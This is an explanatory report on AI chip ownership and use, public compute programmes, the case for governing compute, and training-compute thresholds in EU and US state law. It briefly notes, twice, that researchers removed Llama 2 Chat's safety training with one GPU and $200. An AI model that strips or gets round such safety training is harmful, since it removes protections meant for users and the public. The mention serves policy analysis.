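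Epoch AI also uses "ownership" loosely, assigning chips to the company that controls them even if outside investors legally own part of the data centre. An Epoch AI newsletter gave the five hyperscalers' share as about two-thirds rather than 71%, but the inputs are too uncertain for the difference to be significant.

### The largest users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading AI developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

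| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

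The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's running chips if installation takes three months, and 51% if it takes six. In May, Epoch AI concluded that these developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The newer figures support that conclusion unless installation takes about six months or longer.

Much of the rest runs products that few people consider frontier AI. Meta used roughly half its compute in mid-2025 to choose which posts and ads to show people, according to outside estimates. Google says that about half its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Gemini. Smaller AI developers and people working on biology, robotics and image generation also need chips.

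The quality of the evidence differs between developers. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses to estimate its number of chips, assuming that OpenAI's suppliers bought the same mix of Nvidia models as everyone else. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

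The main source for Anthropic's capacity is a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put it at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill was 42% of OpenAI's. Both figures can be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI did for Nvidia's. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta have the widest ranges because their parent companies don't disclose how they divide their chips.

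The attribution of some of this compute is also debatable. When a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure, Microsoft runs the model on its own chips. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI did not pay for it and may not have controlled it. Including it could raise the total by up to about 25%. Anthropic pays for the equivalent compute at its cloud partners, so Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total.

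OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If the two companies together started with 20% of the total and both kept up that pace, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, since chip production could not easily support it. But the companies' faster growth means that control over the use of AI chips could become as concentrated as their ownership.

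### What a count of owners or users misses

A regulator who had only a list of chip owners would see little of OpenAI's compute, even though OpenAI may have used more than any other developer in 2025. The list would also miss changes in who uses the chips. When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a whole cluster passed from one AI developer to another without changing owner. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would be listed under the foreign data centres that own them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026.

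A list of the main AI developers leaves out chips that are used for other work but could train a frontier model. Meta can move chips from its advertising systems to its AI lab without buying anything, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Meta has done so since late 2025. The list also doesn't identify the companies that physically control the chips and can therefore count them, secure them and cut off a customer.

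Even a regulator with both lists would not know how large a developer's training runs were. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than the final training of models.

### Public and private shares

In 2019 governments and universities owned about 60% of the performance of the world's known AI supercomputers, and companies owned less than 40%. By 2025 companies had about 80% and the public sector about 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Projects that had mixed ownership or got more than a quarter of their money from a government made up the rest.

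These shares come from a dataset of about 500 systems, which covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Companies are less likely than public bodies to publish details of their machines, so the true private share may be higher. But public researchers can rent private clusters, so the public sector can use more compute than it owns.

Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. These projects made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but companies rather than governments appear to own most of the resulting clusters.

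### National shares

According to Epoch AI, the same dataset showed about three-quarters of GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China in May 2025. Germany, Japan and France, long important in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares. The Chinese figure is the least reliable. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure.

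A newer estimate avoids the need to find each cluster. Epoch AI has used customs records and domestic production data to work out where chips go. Of the AI compute supplied since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. (The resemblance to the hyperscalers' 71% is a coincidence. One figure is about location and the other about ownership, and American companies also build data centres abroad.)

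The American share of new compute seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarises the customs data, puts it at 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average.

### What concentration means for oversight

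Concentrated ownership makes supervision easier. Rules covering only the five hyperscalers, SpaceX and CoreWeave would reach the owners of about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. Reaching the same share through users would be much harder, because the five developers in the table account for perhaps 40% of use and the rest is spread among many customers and products.

The five hyperscalers have a strong position in any negotiation with governments. Their capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 equaled 2.3% of US economic output, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*, although some of that money went abroad. A government considering strict rules has to weigh the chance that these companies will delay projects or build elsewhere.

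Countries with few chips worry instead that foreign companies or governments could cut off their access. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that develops scenarios for Europe's future, argues that others would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's compute. The argument is plausible if the chips' owner could cut off foreign users in return. It is weaker if that owner is an American company, because Washington may have more influence over the company than the data centre's host country does.

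### The competition argument

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Google's quarter of the world's compute contributes 625 points, Meta's 11–12% contributes about 130, and the other three hyperscalers add at least 400. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so with a total of around 1,200, the ownership of AI chips is moderately concentrated by this measure.

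The index probably understates the problem for a company that needs to rent a very large cluster. Meta has no cloud division, and Google uses much of its compute for its own products. Few of the remaining owners can offer hundreds of thousands of chips.

Critics are more concerned about companies that operate at several stages of the industry. A bulletin by three economists at the Bank for International Settlements, summarised in Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026), divides AI production into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, data, models and applications. The large US-listed companies in the study were typically active in a couple of these layers in 2000, but in recent years the average has been three or more.

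An AI developer may depend on a competitor for compute. Google rents compute to Anthropic and owns part of the company, while Google's Gemini competes with Anthropic's Claude. When chips are scarce, such a supplier could serve its own lab first or charge its rival more. The rival's orders might also reveal its plans. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic could make it harder for the developers to change supplier and could give the cloud companies sensitive information.

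One argument against breaking up large owners is that AI compute is cheaper at large scale. Big buyers pay less per chip and borrow at lower rates, and a cloud company with many customers can give one customer the chips that another isn't using. A breakup could therefore raise costs. It could also leave each new company with clusters too small for the largest training runs.

Renting also lets new companies compete without owning data centres. Anthropic's compute grew from about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.2 million a year later, though it owned almost no chips. This is good evidence that dependence on rivals has not stopped Anthropic from getting compute so far. It is weaker evidence about smaller companies, which don't have Amazon and Google as investors and cannot sign contracts worth billions of dollars.

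University researchers have even less to spend. At $2 per GPU-hour, slightly less than the typical price in 2024, renting 1,000 H100s for 30 days (720,000 GPU-hours) would cost about $1.4 million. Most academic groups cannot pay that for one experiment, so they either work with smaller models or depend on what companies choose to give them.

### Public compute programmes

Governments have responded by building or funding clusters for researchers and smaller companies. In Britain, the University of Bristol's Isambard-AI opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200s. Each combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation, so the machine has about 5,400 H100e. The British government aims to expand public AI computing capacity 20-fold by 2030.

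The European Union's largest public machine is JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, with about 24,000 of the same chips. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", which would have about 100,000 advanced chips each. Public money would cover only part of the cost, and companies would help build and run the gigafactories.

The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers time on government computers and on capacity donated by companies. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full programme. In October 2025, the Department of Energy announced a much larger system, Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Oracle, one of the five hyperscalers, is a partner in the project.

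Private clusters are far larger. Colossus 2 has about 60 times the compute of JUPITER and 270 times that of Isambard-AI. Even a European gigafactory with 100,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's GB200 would have only about 250,000 H100e, a sixth of Colossus 2. Private spending is also far larger. The five hyperscalers spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $2.5 billion a day. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the task force's six-year budget in about a day and that of the European fund in less than two weeks.

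These public machines are still large enough for serious research. At the 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision used earlier, training one model with 10^25 FLOP would take all of Isambard-AI about 54 days and all of JUPITER 12. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take Isambard-AI about 18 months and the whole Abilene site three days. But public machines divide their time among hundreds of projects. They can therefore support academic work on small and medium-sized models, including safety tests that companies have little reason to pay for, but not a government's own frontier developer.

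Public programmes buy most of their chips from Nvidia, which is also the hyperscalers' main supplier. A government that wants a cluster quickly has to compete with companies that ordered earlier and in larger quantities. It could rent from a cloud company instead, which would give researchers access sooner but leave them dependent on the same few owners.

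## Why compute is treated as something governments can regulate

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute, but governments that regulate the inputs to AI have mostly chosen compute. Tim Hwang made a case for this choice in 2018. Sastry and eighteen colleagues from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere published the first full argument in February 2024. They argued that governments can detect and measure compute and deny it to particular users, and that only a few companies can supply it.

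### Compute compared with data, algorithms and people

A cluster big enough for a frontier training run is hard to hide because the site appears in planning records and satellite images, whereas a dataset or an algorithm can be stored unnoticed on an ordinary computer.

Chips are also excludable, meaning that an owner can stop others from using them. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it or turn a customer away, and two customers can't use the same capacity at once. Data and algorithms are different because copying them costs almost nothing. Once a researcher has published a method, deleting the original paper doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

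Compute is easy to measure because anyone with access to a data centre can count the chips, and manufacturers publish their speeds. Skill is much harder to measure. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary between fields. People also have rights to privacy and free association, which limit how far a government may track or direct them.

The supply chain adds to a government's influence, because rules that bind ASML, TSMC and a few other companies affect the whole market.

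The table shows how Sastry and colleagues rate each input, along with the finished model. The ratings are their judgements rather than measurements.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
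| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The last column helps explain why the authors want governments to act before a model exists. A single copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so someone who steals the weights can use it without regulators seeing it. A single use may also do serious harm, for instance if a model designs a new pathogen and the design spreads. The authors expect governments to regulate the use of finished models as well, but they don't think this alone would prevent the worst cases.

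A government also needs a reason to control compute, not just the ability. The authors argue that compute largely determines which companies can build the most capable models. The compute used to train notable AI systems grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years, and researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships in which a model's performance on its training task improves as compute increases.

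*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that policymakers used to treat compute as a bottleneck for frontier research but now treat it as a sign that a model could serve as a weapon. Sastry and colleagues support this objection with the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes and reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 operations, roughly a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. They accept that compute is a poor guide to the danger of specialised models and limit their main claim to general-purpose frontier models.

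### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues propose three uses for control over compute. They call the first visibility, which means knowing who is building advanced AI and on what scale. For example, a US executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government where their large clusters were and how much computing power each had, and to report any training run above 10^26 operations. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, believes the order showed that such reporting is practical, though nobody tested whether it would catch a company that lied.

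The paper also suggests an international chip registry. Manufacturers, resellers and owners would report each transfer of an AI chip, and auditors would check the records against the chips.

Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource does this on a small scale for researchers. A much more ambitious idea is a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most of the world's leading AI chips at market prices and release them at a pace they considered safe. The reserve might review the evidence every six months, deliver half of each order and hold the rest until the next review. Chips lose value in storage, but the reserve could recover some of the cost by leasing them for graphics or other work that doesn't advance AI. Even so, it would probably need hundreds of billions of dollars a year, since the four largest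 buyers planned capital spending of more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on chips and servers.

Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations of AI rules. The main existing instrument is US export controls, which began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Ansari classifies export controls as enforcement, while Sastry and colleagues discuss them mostly under allocation. Both descriptions fit, because the controls determine who gets chips in order to limit what some countries can build.

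Other enforcement ideas depend on hardware that doesn't exist yet. Under multiparty control, chips would start a very large job only after several parties, such as a regulator and an independent auditor, had approved it with cryptographic signatures. Some nuclear weapons have locks that work on the same principle. Sastry and colleagues call this proposal speculative and warn that any one of the parties could veto a job.

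### How well the argument holds in 2026

Large sites have become easier to spot since 2024. Sastry and colleagues described clusters that used dozens of megawatts, whereas Colossus 2 now has well over a thousand. But neither a satellite photograph nor a power bill shows what the chips are doing. Ansari points out that climate simulations and financial models can also use a lot of power, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. Software that analyzes network traffic and chip activity as well as power use has identified training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work.

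The scholar Milton Mueller rejects the premise that compute is detectable enough to govern. According to Ansari, Mueller sees AI compute as "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computing in general. His objection would be strongest if developers could train frontier models across many small, ordinary sites. Companies are still paying for gigawatt sites, which suggests that concentration has large advantages, although they also use those sites to serve customers.

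Governments can exclude a buyer most effectively before the sale. Export controls alone don't show whether a buyer has kept its chips, resold them or rented them out, and a government has no simple way to take back chips that have gone abroad. Access to rented chips is easier to withdraw because the cloud company still has the chips and can cut a customer off at any time, but this only helps a government that has authority over the company.

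Chips with built-in controls could let governments keep regulating them after they are sold. Ansari cites an estimate that the controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers had started in 2026, the controls would not become widespread until sometime between about 2031 and 2034.

Withholding chips also does little about models that are already public. In 2023, researchers used one GPU and $200 to undo the safety training of Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had released.

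Regulators also cannot tell from a chip count whether the chips select advertisements, answer questions or train a frontier model. They depend on developers for figures on training compute, and according to Ansari, the European Union, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking those figures.

Even an accurate figure for training compute can understate what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can reach frontier-level performance if its operator uses more compute when running it, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best. Counting chips is more useful here than counting training operations because the extra work also needs chips, but a chip count still doesn't distinguish dangerous uses from harmless ones.

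Chip design is less concentrated than it was. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90%, but by the end of 2025 Google's TPUs supplied about a fifth of the world's AI compute. This hasn't weakened governments' ability to regulate compute much, since Google, like Nvidia, depends on TSMC to make its chips.

New factories matter more, and their effect depends on where they are. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) notes that the United States and the European Union are each spending about $50 billion on chip industry subsidies. Governments that already control much of the supply chain will have authority over the plants built with that money, but not over Chinese plants. Experts disagree about how close China is to catching up. Ansari cites one assessment that it remains generations behind in key equipment and another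 that its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. He also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's chip industry. If that is right, governments could weaken their influence over the supply chain by using it too aggressively.

### The comparison with nuclear materials

Supporters of compute governance often compare AI chips with uranium. Uranium ore becomes a powder called yellowcake, which an enrichment plant turns into reactor fuel or weapons material. In AI, a factory turns raw materials into chips, which a data centre uses to train a model that may be safe or dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive, and depend on equipment that inspectors can find.

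*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes the comparison between AI chips and nuclear material furthest, arguing that governments should treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the nuclear comparison to propose new institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

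The IAEA's main method is accounting, which means measuring and tracking all the nuclear material in a country, backed by seals, cameras and inspections (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). Sastry and colleagues give such controls some credit for the small number of nuclear-armed states and the absence of nuclear terrorism, though North Korea built weapons despite them. Chips may be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each type of equipment covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59.

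Uranium's enrichment level, however, indicates a good deal about its purpose. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to no more than about 5%, while weapons usually need around 90%. An inspector can measure this difference, but a chip used to train a dangerous model is identical to one used to recommend videos. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a chip is more like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself.

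A trained model is also much easier to spread than a nuclear weapon. A bomb design is of little use without uranium or plutonium, but someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive training. Chips also aren't radioactive, so border guards can't find them with radiation detectors.

The stock of chips changes much faster than a stock of uranium, which stays usable for decades. Sales of computing power are growing about 2.5-fold a year, so chips sold in the past twelve months account for about 60% of all the AI compute ever sold. Inspectors would have to update their records constantly, but a control on new sales alone could affect most of the world's compute within a year or two.

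AI compute also differs from nuclear fuel in who developed and owns it. Private utilities own nuclear fuel, but governments developed the technology first and strictly controlled it before utilities could use it. Companies built the AI industry, and five of them own most of its compute. An international inspectorate would therefore need governments to force their own companies to open their data centres to inspectors.

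*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Those works note several of these differences, and also the lack of a shared view of AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it shows what is likely to fail. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. China could object for the same reason to a chip agreement that left the United States permanently ahead.

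Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament from the nuclear powers. A similar agreement on AI would probably have to offer chips, or time on them, to countries that accepted inspection.

### Objections of principle and the proposed safeguards

Critics of compute governance include the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. One worry is that a government that monitors computing could end up monitoring private life, because computers are involved in almost everything people do. Companies that rent chips also have trade secrets to protect, and a regulator's records on every frontier developer would be an obvious target for spies.

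Sastry and colleagues reply that identity checks should apply only to customers who buy very large amounts of AI compute directly. Cloud companies could carry out the checks using information they already keep for billing, such as chip type and hours used. Few customers would be affected. Renting enough H100s to perform 10^26 operations would cost about $520 million at the 2024 price and utilisation in Sastry and colleagues' example, and around $430 million with the newer GPUs that Google is renting from SpaceX at $11.50 an hour.

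Inspecting the computing work itself is harder to reconcile with privacy. The authors hope that future chips could let a regulator check whether a job complied with the rules without revealing anything else about it. Ansari doubts that any technology can provide both perfect privacy and perfect verification.

Regulating compute could also concentrate power. A government that decides who may use large amounts of compute could deny it to critics, and established AI companies could lobby for rules that keep competitors out. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that this danger comes from the same qualities that make compute governable, because chips that are easy to meter and withhold end up controlled by states and large companies by default. Countries that import chips also worry that a remote off-switch could let the US government shut down their data centres, a power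 the IAEA does not have over reactors.

Heim, Anderljung and colleagues accept that "some things are better ungoverned". In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of their 2024 paper, they also warn readers that several authors worked at OpenAI and call suspicion of bias healthy. To limit abuse, they want laws to restrict what regulators can demand, along with public consultation, court review, protection for whistleblowers and published reports. These protections are sensible in a country with independent courts, but they would do much less for people in an authoritarian state, or for a foreign customer whose chips an American official had switched off.

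Thierer objects on economic grounds that digital technology has grown quickly because people rarely need permission to compute. A threshold that only the largest companies reach today could cover much of the industry in a few years. In response, proponents would exempt consumer devices and ordinary chips and review every threshold at least once a year. By one estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Sastry and colleagues would also use advance controls only for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards.

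The exemption protects people who play games or own phones, but it protects a hospital or drug company that rents AI chips for research only if its use stays below the threshold. Keeping thresholds high becomes harder if small models turn out to be dangerous. A limit low enough to cover a model like AlphaFold 2 would also cover many harmless scientific and commercial models of the same size.

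## Rules triggered by the compute used to train a model

A developer that passes a training-compute threshold may have to notify a regulator or publish the results of safety tests. The European Union sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26. To apply such a rule, a developer has to know which operations count toward the total. Lawmakers face the problem that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

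### The European Union's two lines

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but they explain how the Commission will enforce the Act. Their rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model trained only to transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it performs a single task. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

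The stricter duties begin at 10^25 FLOP. Above this threshold, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses a "systemic risk" to public health, safety or society. Its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties last as long as the model is in use, and they apply even if the developer releases it as open source.

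The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model (or pays someone to develop it) and offers it in the EU under its own name. An American or Chinese company counts if it offers the model there, even free of charge. The definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market, so a model that stays in the laboratory appears to be exempt.

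A provider has to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts. Once it knows that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and the method used to calculate it. If a developer plans a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later decides to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the new total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The two weeks start when the developer makes that decision, even if the extra training has not begun.

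A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model is not dangerous, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark scores showing that the model is well behind the leading ones. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider cannot rely on its safety measures, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the underlying risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

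These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and restrict access to it.

The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act mainly gave companies more time to meet the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. They did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which dates from 2023. By April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

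A leaked list of the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same list gave low priority to the criteria for designating models individually, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). This order is awkward because raising the threshold would leave more capable models below it, and the Commission can reach those only by designating them individually.

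### Which operations count

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used for pre-training (the long first run on a huge body of data), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which is data produced by another model, unless that data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

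Several large items stay out of the total:

- safety tests and other evaluations
- exploratory research and failed experiments
- training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- training of the "parent" model in distillation, in which a large model teaches a smaller one

The treatment of distillation can produce odd results. Suppose a parent model with a trillion parameters (weights) generates a trillion tokens (word fragments) of private training data. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the data requires 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student model with 100 billion parameters on it adds 6 × 10^23. The student's total is 2.6 × 10^24, well under the threshold, even if training the parent took 10^26. But if the developer kept only one sample in ten, the parent had to generate ten trillion tokens, which took 2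 × 10^25 FLOP. The student then exceeds the threshold, mostly because of text it was never trained on.

Developers may calculate the total from their chips and running time, as in the earlier example of 100,000 H100s, or from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to calculate and apply corrections to the parameters. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Austrian regulator RTR has published the same estimate, according to the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

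This formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those should be counted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model above the threshold.

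The Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30%. A developer whose honest estimate is 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25 without having to notify anyone. The margin hardly matters for the largest models, which are far above the threshold, but it could decide the status of a model close to it.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. If the company cannot know the original figure and the model is one with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. For Llama 3 405B, a third of the original compute would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost more than $50 million at the rent Google pays SpaceX. Researchers removed the safety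 training from the smaller Llama 2 Chat for $200. The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk.

### The American line at 10^26

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Developers whose training runs exceeded it had to report to the federal government on those runs, how they protected the model weights, and what their safety tests had found. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but AlphaFold 2 would still have fallen below it.

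California reused the 10^26 figure after President Trump revoked the order. Its law, SB 53, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model must be trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a specialised biology model of any size would not qualify. The total includes compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law does not mention synthetic data or distillation.

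SB 53 applies once a developer starts a training run that it intends to take past the law's compute threshold. The developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. This requirement covers models that the company never releases, which the EU's rules seem not to cover.

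When the governor signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. It also covered models distilled from these at a cost of more than $5 million. Lawmakers had already agreed to replace the cost test with California's $500 million revenue test, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. The amendment making this change passed its second chamber in March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White.

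The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of a frontier model and drops the distillation clause. A small model distilled from a giant one is therefore covered only if its own training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. New York is stricter than California in other ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

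Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because the largest developers offer their models in all three states. This is plausible because the laws are similar, although a developer still has to meet the shortest deadline and the strictest audit rule.

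In Congress, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would use the 10^26 threshold to impose a much heavier duty, requiring developers to submit their models to a Department of Energy evaluation programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act, which representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would base duties on the developer's size and create a uniform national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

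| Measure | Line | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Report training runs, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify within two weeks; assess and reduce risks; report incidents | Applies since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26; more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish reports and risk plans; report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
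| New York RAISE Act | 10^26; more duties above $500 million revenue | As in California, but 72 hours for incidents; ownership statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26; more duties for large developers | Disclosure, incident reports, independent audits | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 | Federal evaluation before release | Introduced September 2025 |
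| FRONTIER Act | Size of developer | Risk plans, audits, incident reports | Introduced July 2026 |

Both federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

### How many models pass, and who checks

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass that threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The ranges are wide because the number of models depends on how much companies invest and how they divide their compute between one very large model and several smaller ones.

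Counts of existing models are uncertain too, especially at the highest levels of training compute. Meta published the size of Llama 3 and the amount of data it used, so anyone could estimate its training compute from those two numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not usually disclose either number for their best models, so outsiders have to estimate compute from the size of a cluster, the length of a training run or the model's performance.

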